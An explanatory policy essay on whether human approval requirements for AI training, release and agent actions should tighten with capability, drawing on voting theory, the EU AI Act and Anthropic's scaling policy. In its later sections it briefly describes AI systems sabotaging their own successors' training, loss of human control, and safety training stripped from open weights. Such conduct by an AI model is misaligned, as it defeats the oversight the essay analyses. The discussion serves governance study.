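# Should Required Human Approval Scale with AI Capability, and at What Cost?

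## What counts as approval, and what can be made stricter

Human approval is permission that a person or group must give before someone may train an AI model, make it available, or let it carry out an action. Since about 2023, legislators, AI companies and researchers have proposed many such requirements, often ones that make permission harder to get for more capable models. Other industries have long had similar rules. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

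An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that a company sets by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. This process is called training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best at the time. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, so that it can act as well as write.

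### Approval and its neighbours

Approval differs from other checks because the activity has to wait for an answer. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) sorts the common proposals for regulating AI into four kinds. Disclosure means telling the public about a system, and registration means telling the government. In an audit, an outsider checks, before or after release, whether a system complies with a rule or standard. Only licensing requires a company to get permission before it develops or deploys a system. The categories overlap a little. If a government bans the use of unregistered models, then use also has to wait for registration, though nobody has to decide whether the model is safe.

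Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act is a clear case of notification. A company whose model crosses a certain size must tell the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that its model is a harmless exception, and the Commission may reject the argument and put the model on a public list. The procedure does not require the company to stop work while it waits for the Commission's reply.

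Monitoring happens while a system runs, and liability comes later, when a court makes someone pay for harm. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for acting before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for mostly detecting failures, repairing them or changing incentives afterwards. They count liability, appeals and accident reports among the after-the-fact tools. Approval is a form of control, but they warn that some systems include a human only as a formality, with no real room for that person's judgment.

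*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses a stricter definition, reserving "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Because the regulator can refuse, the firm has a reason to test properly. In the broader sense used here, a signature alone still counts as approval, though a weak form of it.

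### One model, three permissions

Suppose a company, Alder, plans to build a frontier model called Heron. Both are invented, but the rules that apply to them come from real proposals and laws.

Alder first asks for permission to train. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modeled on the FAA's certification of aircraft, would require Alder to get a "Training Authorization" for any model above a large computing threshold. The application would describe the model, the timeline and the expected growth in its abilities, and show that Alder had put agreed security measures in place. It is hard for the regulator to judge a model that does not exist yet. One reason to require approval this early is the risk of theft, since a finished model is essentially a single computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to make. While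 Heron trains, Alder and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment, with experiments to test each one.

The next approval is for release, and it must come before a model becomes available to anyone, inside the company or out. Alder's own engineers will probably use Heron to write code before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licences at the development stage, the deployment stage or both, noted that development and deployment overlap because companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers before launch. A rule that covered only the public launch would let Alder use Heron internally for months without anyone's permission. *Certified Safe* gives unsanctioned internal use as the main example of the non-compliance such a regime would face. At the public stage of the *Certified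 Safe* scheme, Alder would run the agreed experiments, the regulator would check them, and a successful model would receive a card stating the conditions of legal use.

Suppose a travel firm connects Heron to its bookings and payments. A customer wants to cancel a trip, and Heron proposes a refund of $900. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should check each action separately, when the agent calls an outside tool, instead of giving the agent broad credentials at the start. It also separates authentication from authorization. The payment system may have proof that the request comes from Heron but no evidence that Heron is allowed to refund this customer this amount. An automatic rule can settle many such questions, but action approval, as the term is used here, means that a person must agree to the step or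 to a plan containing it.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, an organisation using a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The three permissions differ in how often they are needed, what evidence is available, and how much damage a mistake can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and that they do so only once or twice a year. An agent might call its tools thousands of times in a day. A month-long review is therefore conceivable for a training run but impractical for an individual action such as issuing a refund. But the evidence improves at each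 stage, from forecasts before training to test results before release and the actual request before an action. Mistakenly approving a release can affect every user at once, while the damage from one wrongly approved action is usually confined to one place.

### Six ways to be stricter

Stringency is how hard an approval is to get. It depends on at least six things, and a rule-maker can change each one independently. The table shows how each could be changed for Heron's public release.

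| What changes | Looser rule | Stricter rule | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required share: the fraction of the deciding body that must say yes | 5 of 9 board members | 6 of 9 (a two-thirds supermajority), or all 9 | Bargaining, and deadlock when a few hold out |
| Deciding body: who has a vote | Alder's managers | Managers, outside scientists and members of the public | Choosing and informing more people |
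| Layers of review | One committee | A committee, then an outside evaluator, then a regulator | Queues at each stage |
| Burden of proof | Reviewers must find a danger | Alder must demonstrate safety | Experiments |
| Review period | 30 days | 90 days | Delay, for safe models too |
| Default when nobody answers | Silence means yes | Silence means no | Stalled requests when reviewers are overworked |

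"More approval" can mean any row of this table, and the rows are poor substitutes for one another. In 1937 an American drug company put a liquid medicine on sale after its own control laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance and cleared it. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A second signature from the same laboratory would not have helped, because its tests gave no evidence about toxicity. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main cost of this kind of regulation also comes from producing evidence, through the experiments that firms must run beforehand, and not from the agency's decision.

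The required share and the deciding body are easy to confuse. The European two-person rule requires unanimity, but only from two people. Three Alder employees who must all agree need a higher share than a large assembly that decides by simple majority, yet the assembly may do far more for people outside the company. Raising the share protects people who would otherwise be outvoted but makes decisions slower and harder to reach, a tradeoff that has its own theory.

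Extra layers of approval can catch more dangerous requests, but they also add delay and block more harmless ones. Suppose each of three layers takes two weeks, catches half of all dangerous requests and wrongly refuses one harmless request in ten. If the layers err independently, together they catch 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent, of the dangerous requests. They also take six weeks and refuse 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, of the harmless ones. If reviewers at all three layers rely on the same test report and miss the same things, most of the extra protection is lost, but approval still takes six weeks.

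The effect of a time limit on review depends on what happens when it expires. After the 1937 deaths, Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to deny an application; in 1962 it extended the period to 180 days. A longer limit gives the reviewer more time to find a reason to refuse if silence means approval, but mainly prolongs the applicant's wait if silence means denial. The length of review has also been disputed for AI. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft of a 2026 US executive order allowed the government up to 90 days to look at new models before release, and that the final version allowed 30. That review is voluntary, so a company that declines to take part breaks no approval rule. The order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the text quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order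 Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

### What capability means and how people measure it

A system's capability is what people can get it to do when they try. A rule that tightens with capability needs a capability threshold, a measured level at which stricter treatment begins. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks three measures of capability in order of increasing accuracy and cost.

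The easiest measure of capability to apply is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies extra duties to models with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, so a rule requiring approval for training has little else to rely on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that outsiders who operate or monitor the computing facilities may be able to verify it.

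Compute is a crude measure of ability, though. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The California report recommends against using compute alone. Companies can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that imposes an obligation based on the compute used to answer.

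Another measure is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks measure performance directly, but they become less useful as questions leak into training data, and they no longer distinguish the leading models once all of them score near the top. The most expensive measure is a test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model gives real help with biological or chemical weapons, breaks into computers or copies itself to other machines. Toh and Jain would give these tests the most weight in deciding which models belong in the most restricted category. That seems right for release approval, since by then there is a model to test. A decision about whether to begin a training run can only extrapolate from tests of earlier models.

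### Capability, risk and reliability

None of these measures captures risk, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both depend on circumstances. Heron has the same capability whether it is drafting holiday brochures or controlling a power grid, but it could do far more harm in the second role. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale of autonomy to capture part of this difference. At level 0 a system only answers prompts, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. Risk also depends on how a model is released. If Alder publishes Heron's weights, other people can remove its safety training. Researchers have done this to one large open model for under $200 of computing.

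Measures more closely tied to harm would be useful, but they tend to become available late. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that training compute is easy to measure reliably but may be a poor indicator of risk, while statistics on how people use a released model may be a good indicator but hard to collect. Those statistics also don't exist until after the model is released, so they can't inform the decision to approve its release.

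Reliability is a separate property that covers whether a system does its work the same way each time, copes with small disturbances, fails in foreseeable ways and limits the damage when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. One of their scores is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, because both are consistent. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

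Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The newest models did break fewer rules and judge their own chances of success better, and two sets of tasks are limited evidence about agents in general. The difference between accuracy and reliability still matters for approval. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Heron's lapses take up some of a clerk's time if the clerk checks every refund, and cost the travel firm money if no one does.

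Proposals differ on which of these properties should determine how strict approval is, and on who should give it. One view, found in company safety frameworks and several bills, is that approval should become stricter as capability rises. Another is that the most capable systems should require the consent of many people, because many would be harmed if the decision went wrong. Critics of both views would still require approval, but would base the requirement on something else, such as how a system is used or how autonomous it is. Some would relax approval as a system proves reliable, even as its capability grows.

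## How many people should have to agree: external cost and decision cost

The standard account of that tradeoff comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group. The person chooses before any proposal has come up, without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. They expect to lose some of the time, so they look for the rule with the lowest expected cost across all the group's decisions.

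### Protection against the price of agreement

External cost is the harm a person expects to suffer from other people's decisions. In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock start from the loosest rule, under which any one member can commit the whole group. Their example is a town where any resident may order street repairs and the property tax adjusts to cover the bill. Each resident gets most of the benefit of a smoother road outside their house but pays only a small part of the price, so the town spends too much on roads. Fewer such orders go through if two residents have to agree, and fewer still if three do. The external cost reaches zero when everybody must agree, since nobody will knowingly vote for something that harms them.

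Under a unanimity rule, a group can still approve a project that harms some members if those who gain compensate those who lose. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. If the damage costs more than a smoke filter, the householders can help pay for the filter and both sides can end up better off. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision costs were zero.

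Decision cost is the time, effort, bargaining and delay that agreement takes. It rises slowly at first as more people have to agree. When a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100 and one member asks too much, its sponsors can turn to somebody else. When it needs all 100, they can't, and each member can demand the whole gain from the project in exchange for one vote. Members can gain by holding out, and many good bargains never happen. Buchanan and Tullock count those lost bargains as part of decision cost, so they expect it to rise sharply near unanimity.

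*The Costs of Decision-Making* uses a zoning rule from some American cities to illustrate the difference between requiring nearly everyone's consent and requiring everyone's. A landowner could get an exception to the zoning plan unless the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property protested. One stubborn neighbour had little leverage, because a lone protest failed, and would probably accept a reasonable offer. If the rule had required every neighbour's consent, the same person could have held out for the full value of the exception. This is the closest of the book's examples to an AI approval, because in both cases a private party wants to do something that may hurt others and has to wait for their permission.

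The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs, and it varies with the kind of decision. If a decision could take away someone's property or basic rights, the external cost stays high until almost everyone must agree, and a sensible person would accept a lot of bargaining to get something close to a veto. For routine matters such as fire prevention or mosquito control, the same person would accept a rule that requires far fewer people to agree. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about simple majority, and in their view 51 percent is not much better than 49.

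The rule also affects whether a decision is worth making collectively. An activity may be worth deciding together under a two-thirds rule but not under a one-third rule, which lets through too many harmful decisions, or under unanimity, which requires too much bargaining.

### A worked example

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without formulas. The formulas and numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose a board must approve the release of Heron, the imaginary frontier model. Let *q* be the required share of the board. Let the external cost be *S*(1 − *q*)², where *S* is the harm people would expect if nobody's agreement were needed, and let the decision cost be *cq*², where *c* is the cost of getting everyone to agree. The total is

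*S*(1 − *q*)² + *cq*²

Raising *q* slightly saves external cost at the rate 2*S*(1 − *q*) and adds decision cost at the rate 2*cq*. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

*q* = *S* / (*S* + *c*)

The best share is 50 percent when *S* = *c*, 75 percent when *S* = 3*c* and 90 percent when *S* = 9*c*. On a board of 20 people, those shares are 10, 15 and 18 votes.

The best share depends only on the ratio of *S* to *c*. Suppose the two are equal for Heron, and that its successor's greater capability makes the possible harm nine times as large. If the cost of deciding stays the same, the best share rises from 50 to 90 percent. But if the cost of deciding also rises ninefold, perhaps because the evidence is harder to judge and each month of delay forgoes more benefit, the best share stays at 50 percent. Required agreement should therefore scale with capability only if the stakes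 grow faster than the cost of deciding. That could easily be true of some dangers, since a board probably doesn't need nine times as long to discuss a model that could do nine times the damage. But it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of approval.

The same ratio appears in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), which studies votes that arrive over time, where a group can stop once one side is far enough ahead. Stopping too soon risks adopting the minority's choice, while waiting takes time. The chance of a late reversal shrinks exponentially as votes come in, but the loss from delay grows only in proportion to the wait. This suggests that higher stakes justify waiting for more evidence, but that each tenfold rise in the stakes adds a roughly fixed amount to the evidence needed.

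The formula *cq*² understates the cost of holdouts. At *S* = 9*c*, it gives unanimity a total cost of *c*, against 0.9*c* for the best rule, a much smaller gap than Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. An alternative, *cq*²/(2(1 − *q*)), gives the same decision cost at 50 percent but grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. With that curve, the best share at *S* = 9*c* falls from 90 percent to about 71 percent.

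Avoidance has a similar effect. Suppose that stricter rules drive more projects out of reach, so that a share *eq* of them escapes approval altogether, by moving abroad or by staying just under a threshold. If escape adds a cost of *Seq* to the original formula, the best share becomes

*q* = *S*(1 − *e*/2) / (*S* + *c*)

With *S* = 9*c* and *e* = 0.4, that is 72 percent instead of 90. About 29 percent of projects escape at 72 percent, compared with the 36 percent that would escape at 90.

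| Stakes compared with decision cost | Best share, basic formula | With costly holdouts | With avoidance (*e* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = *c* | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| *S* = 3*c* | 75% | 59% | 60% |
| *S* = 9*c* | 90% | 71% | 72% |

The avoidance term is a bit crude, because it adds a cost for projects that escape but still counts them in the other two costs. Correcting this lowers the 72 percent to about 69. More importantly, avoidance caps the best share at 1 − *e*/2 in this model, however high the stakes *S*. When *e* is 0.4, the cap is 80 percent. If more capable models are also more tempting to develop outside the rules, the best share can fall as capability rises. For example, it drops from 71 percent to 63 if *S* goes from 3*c* to 9*c* while *e* goes from 0.1 to 0.6.

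### The case for simple majority

Other theorists think Buchanan and Tullock dismissed simple majority too quickly. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule gives an individual member the best chance of getting their way. A member can be disappointed because the group adopts something they opposed, or because it rejects something they wanted. If members vote independently, yes and no are equally likely, and the two disappointments are equally bad, simple majority is best. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

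On a committee of five, a member gets their way 69 percent of the time (11 times out of 16) when three must agree, 63 percent when four must agree, and 53 percent when all five must. Under unanimity, every member can block proposals they dislike, but the proposals they favor almost never pass.

The result depends heavily on treating an unwanted change and an unwanted refusal as equally bad. In the committee of five, four out of five becomes the best rule once an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as an unwanted refusal, and unanimity becomes the best once it is more than four times as bad. So Rae's theorem and the argument for supermajorities are compatible, and the disagreement is over how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If Alder publishes Heron's weights, it can never recall them, while a board that refuses can reconsider next month. That asymmetry favours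 requiring a higher share to agree. It is much weaker for the travel firm's $900 refund, where either mistake does little harm and someone can usually correct it.

Rae also doubted that external cost and decision cost can be added on a single scale. The worry is fair, since external cost is harm and decision cost is largely time. Any choice of rule still trades one against the other, even if nobody states how much time a given reduction in harm is worth, and reasonable people who weigh the two differently will want different rules.

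A separate objection is that supermajority rules are unfair because they favour the status quo. May's theorem, a 1952 result in the mathematics of voting, shows that between two options, and given some milder conditions, only simple majority treats all voters alike and both options alike. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, his New Republic review of a book by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, that a minority already suffering under the existing arrangement needs change to be easy. Supermajority rules are usually defended as protection for minorities, but whom they protect depends on what happens when the vote fails.

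Supporters of supermajorities accept the theorem but dispute how much it proves. Michael Rappaport, another legal scholar, argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that it shows only that favouring one option needs a justification, and that good justifications often exist. According to Vermeule's review, Schwartzberg generally favours majority rule but allows an exception for juries, which may have to convict by a large majority or unanimously to give the innocent extra protection. An approval requirement for AI is deliberately biased in the same way, but whoever writes the rule chooses which side it favours. If two-thirds of a board must approve Heron's release, a third of the board plus one can block it to protect the public, whereas if two-thirds must agree to stop the release, the same number can keep it from being stopped, which protects Alder.

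### Harm from doing nothing

Buchanan and Tullock's claim that external cost vanishes at unanimity looks odd if people are already being harmed. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that consent from everyone is logically impossible when people disagree, because doing nothing is also a policy and somebody will live under an outcome they rejected. If the residents near a smoky factory want limits on the smoke and its owner vetoes them, the residents go on breathing smoke they never agreed to, even though nobody has imposed a new rule. Rae adds that unanimity lets the owner of twenty-seven fur coats keep them all while a neighbour's sick child goes hungry.

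Buchanan and Tullock have a partial reply. *The Rule of Unanimity* treats failure to act together, when acting would help, as an opportunity cost, and they include lost bargains in the cost of deciding. Their decision cost therefore includes the harm from inaction, but the reply works only if whoever applies the model counts that harm. Someone who measures decision cost only in meeting hours will conclude that much too large a share of people should have to agree.

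Suppose Heron's successor could speed up drug research. Refusing or delaying its release would then cost more than refusing Heron did, because patients would wait longer for better drugs. The same increase in capability that raises *S* also raises *c*. How much each rises will vary with the model, so someone who expects large benefits and modest dangers could accept the whole theory and still conclude that more capable models need less agreement.

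### Whether the curves have the right shape

In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) replaced Buchanan and Tullock's hand-drawn curves with simulations of 100 voters in three groups. In their basic case, one group tends to lose from a proposal, one to break even and one to gain, and all the voters misjudge their own interests by a random amount. With a single take-it-or-leave-it vote and evenly matched groups, the expected external cost hardly changes as the requirement rises to 45 votes, drops steeply between 45 and 55, and stays close to zero after that. A requirement of 60 votes protects people about as well as unanimity, but only because the proposal almost certainly fails, and the measure leaves out the benefits of blocked proposals.

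The best requirement changes when the sponsors can revise a failed proposal and try again, with a small decision cost for each round. If revisions quickly make the proposal better for everyone, the best requirement is 95 votes for a typical voter and 99 for someone in the worst-off group. If each revision helps less than the one before, the figures are 82 and 88. If the decision cost of each round is ten times higher, the best requirement is much lower. A high requirement is therefore most useful when an applicant can fix what the objectors dislike. A demanding board helps if Alder can answer a refusal with a safer version of Heron in a few weeks, but if nobody knows how to make the model safer, more rounds only add to the decision cost.

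Dougherty and colleagues also found cases where stricter rules make outcomes worse. In one, each revision helps half the voters at the expense of the other half. The external cost then rises as the requirement goes from about 40 to 50 votes, because the early, milder versions fail and a harsher one passes. In another, one group persistently underestimates its own gains, and rules that require more than about 85 votes often reject proposals that would have helped everyone. These results come from parameters the researchers chose, and the simulated voters never bargain or bluff, so the model leaves out the holdout behaviour that Buchanan and Tullock thought most important near unanimity. The model also counts people's losses but not their gains, which Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge might lead to the wrong rule.

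There may be no best share in the middle. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that the usual picture assumes each extra vote adds less protection and more decision cost than the one before. Either assumption can fail. If people fear confiscation, most of the protection may come from the last few votes. Undecided voters may also follow a crowd, which makes later votes easier to win than early ones. If both happen, the total cost is highest somewhere in the middle, and the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision, whichever has the lower total cost. If one cost rises exactly as fast as the other falls, every share is equally good, and the group needs some other reason to choose.

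Nguyen's real-life example of unanimity is voting inside ruling Communist parties, which does little to recommend the rule. Members who dissented risked their careers, so their votes reflected fear as much as agreement. It is easier to imagine an expert board where only requiring the last few votes adds protection. Suppose one of Alder's 20 reviewers understands how a model might help someone make a pathogen. If Alder raises the requirement from 15 votes to 19, the others can still outvote that reviewer. Only unanimity guarantees that the objection counts, unless Alder gives that reviewer a veto on biological risks. A single veto would make agreement much easier to reach than giving one to all 20.

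Dougherty and colleagues also describe an attempt to defend simple majority rule within the cost model. The economist Dennis Mueller suggested that decision costs jump when the requirement falls to half or below, because a group could then pass a measure with 43 votes and repeal it with 45. That would often make a bare majority the rule with the lowest total cost. The argument doesn't apply where the same procedure can't reverse a decision. For example, four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five can't undo it.

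### Supermajority as a filter

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend supermajorities on different grounds. In an essay for the Hoover Institution from about 1999, they worry about government spending that benefits organised groups at everyone else's expense. They argue that good laws tend to attract more votes than bad ones, so a higher threshold blocks a larger share of bad laws than of good ones. A higher threshold also offsets lobbying. In an invented example, if a lobby controls 15 votes in a legislature of 100, a bill that needs 51 votes has to win only 36 of the 85 independent members, or 42 percent. A bill that needs 58 votes has to win 43 of the 85, which is a majority. In Law & Liberty's *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules*, Rappaport says that this model differs from Buchanan and Tullock's but leads to similar conclusions.

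McGinnis and Rappaport also suggest a way to weaken holdouts. A two-thirds requirement for all spending would let a minority threaten to shut down the government, so they would let a simple majority approve up to 90 percent of the previous year's total and require two-thirds only above that. The equivalent for Heron might be to let Alder keep the existing model in service by an ordinary vote while the board argues about the new one. McGinnis and Rappaport expect interest groups to look for ways around the spending rule. Instead of asking for a subsidy, for example, a group might get a law passed that makes supermarkets give discounts to the elderly. They think such substitution would be limited because the supermarkets would fight back. The Hoover Institution essay contains no measurements of any of this, so the filter is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown.

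The argument works only when the organised interests mostly want approval. A developer seeking permission to release its own model does, but an established company might lobby the same board to refuse a competitor. A supermajority rule would make that company's job easier, because it would need to win over fewer members to block approval. Rappaport sees a related problem with existing regulations that special interests want to keep, and considers requiring a supermajority only to add rules, not to remove them.

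### Whose agreement counts

Everything so far assumes that the voters are the people who bear the consequences. Requiring five Alder employees to agree unanimously before releasing Heron protects each of them from the other four. It does not protect a hospital whose computers someone attacks with Heron's help, because none of the five bears the consequences of that attack.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock also advise enlarging the group as long as the harm to those left out exceeds the added cost of deciding. A simple majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 but 501 in a group of 1,000, so they expect larger groups to require a smaller share of their members to agree. A body that represents everyone affected by a frontier model may have to outvote more of its members than a small committee would, but it could still protect the public better.

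*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues that any rule short of unanimity binds some affected people without their authorization, and recommends admitting this instead of calling it consent. Another option is to give more votes to those with more at stake. According to *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), the economist Marc Fleurbaey extended Rae and Taylor's theorem to show that majority voting maximises total expected benefit if each person's vote is weighted by how much they stand to gain or lose. These weights are hard to measure because, as *The Axiom of Consent* notes, people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes once votes depend on them, so someone has to check their claims.

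Two of Buchanan and Tullock's conditions fit AI poorly. They assume that people choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on, but Alder knows it will be the applicant. They also note that being able to move away limits both costs, because people will leave once bad decisions or bargaining burden them more than moving would. People can't move away from a model whose weights are circulating worldwide the way they can leave a town with wasteful street repairs.

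Buchanan and Tullock thought that external costs and decision costs are both highest in communities with sharply different interests, because members there most want vetoes and also have the hardest time bargaining. They advised such communities to decide fewer things collectively and leave more to private choice. This advice helps little when people fear the private choice itself, which here is a company's decision to release a model.

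## The view that approval should tighten as capability rises

Many people who worry about what a company might release want permission to become harder to get as models become more capable, but they do not want to stop companies from building frontier models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one of them. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people when badly designed or operated. He wants the government to treat models as the FAA treats airliners, and to block or reverse a release if a model falls short of high safety standards.

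### The case for a rising bar

The argument begins with the claim that the worst mistake an approver could make gets worse as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has one threshold for models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could replace an expert who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and so let a well-funded team develop a new weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19. Wrongly approving a model at the higher threshold could lead to many more deaths than wrongly approving one at the lower threshold.

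Most of those people would have no connection with the developer. Someone who dies in an epidemic that Heron helped to start was probably never Alder's customer, and certainly never agreed to Heron's release. Alder could not afford to compensate for harm on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to protect these people. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the external cost is very high and falls almost entirely on outsiders.

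Some of the harm might also be permanent. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research because Anthropic considers their potential harm severe and difficult to reverse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the extreme cases: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They caution that evidence of serious disruption is not evidence of any of these, since each step from accident to catastrophe needs its own argument.

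Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the simple claim that more capable AI means more danger. They argue that danger depends on the gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can monitor and interrupt. If control improves as fast as capability, the gap stays the same, although a constant gap may already be unsafe. The case for tightening approval therefore also needs the premise that control tends to lag behind capability. Whether it does must be judged for particular dangers rather than measured, because there is no agreed scale for capability or control.

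In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models. Congress enacted neither proposal. Amodei writes that Anthropic favoured transparency laws at the time because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law, in his view, might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. If models later come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects to want something stricter.

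That plan would tighten approval by passing a new law at each stage. The alternative is to write the later stages into the first law, as thresholds that take effect when a model reaches them. Amodei thinks policy is already at least a year behind the technology, which is a reason to prefer thresholds. If Congress takes several years over each stage, the stricter law will arrive after the models it was meant for. But thresholds written early may cover the wrong dangers, which was his reason for waiting in 2023. A sensible compromise is to fix in advance who will have the power to refuse approval, and to let the tests be updated.

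### How a company decides

Company frameworks already use thresholds. If Alder adopted version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, it would first check whether Heron had crossed any of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive work, such as training their own successors, and could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth concerns automated research and development (R&D).

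Anthropic defines the R&D threshold most precisely. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A company also meets it if AI capabilities make two years of normal progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. For example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

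Because no fixed test determines whether Heron has crossed a threshold, Alder's experts would gather evidence and write a Risk Report. The policy requires these reports every three to six months, and colleagues would look for weaknesses in each one. Anthropic used to specify more of its tests in advance. In 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

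Judging the evidence has become harder as models have improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the R&D threshold then in force, but reported that ruling out such a crossing was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. A well-founded decision can therefore take more work to reach as the stakes rise, which weakens the case for asking more people to agree.

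Anthropic ties safeguards to capability thresholds. For the known kinds of weapon, it plans to maintain automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, special access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways round the filters. At the R&D threshold, it plans ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would also log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, and it does not promise to follow them on its own.

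At all four thresholds, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, approve the Risk Report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The policy gives neither body a routine veto.

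The one exception is that the board and the Trust must also approve the report when AI risk across the industry is high and the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that this company adds little to it. This does make approval stricter, because it adds two bodies, one of them fairly independent, to the two insiders. But the added requirement depends on which argument the company uses, so a far more capable model would still need only the two insiders' approval if its developer claimed to have made it safe in absolute terms.

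Timing weakens the approval further. A Risk Report covers models already in use on a given date, and a new release doesn't require a new report. For an unusually capable new model, Alder would have to publish a separate analysis when it released the model to the public. For risky internal use, it would have 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis, so its engineers could be using Heron before anyone outside saw it. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions but is also an Alder employee.

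### What happened at the threshold

Events in late 2026 tested the policy. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, just under two, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

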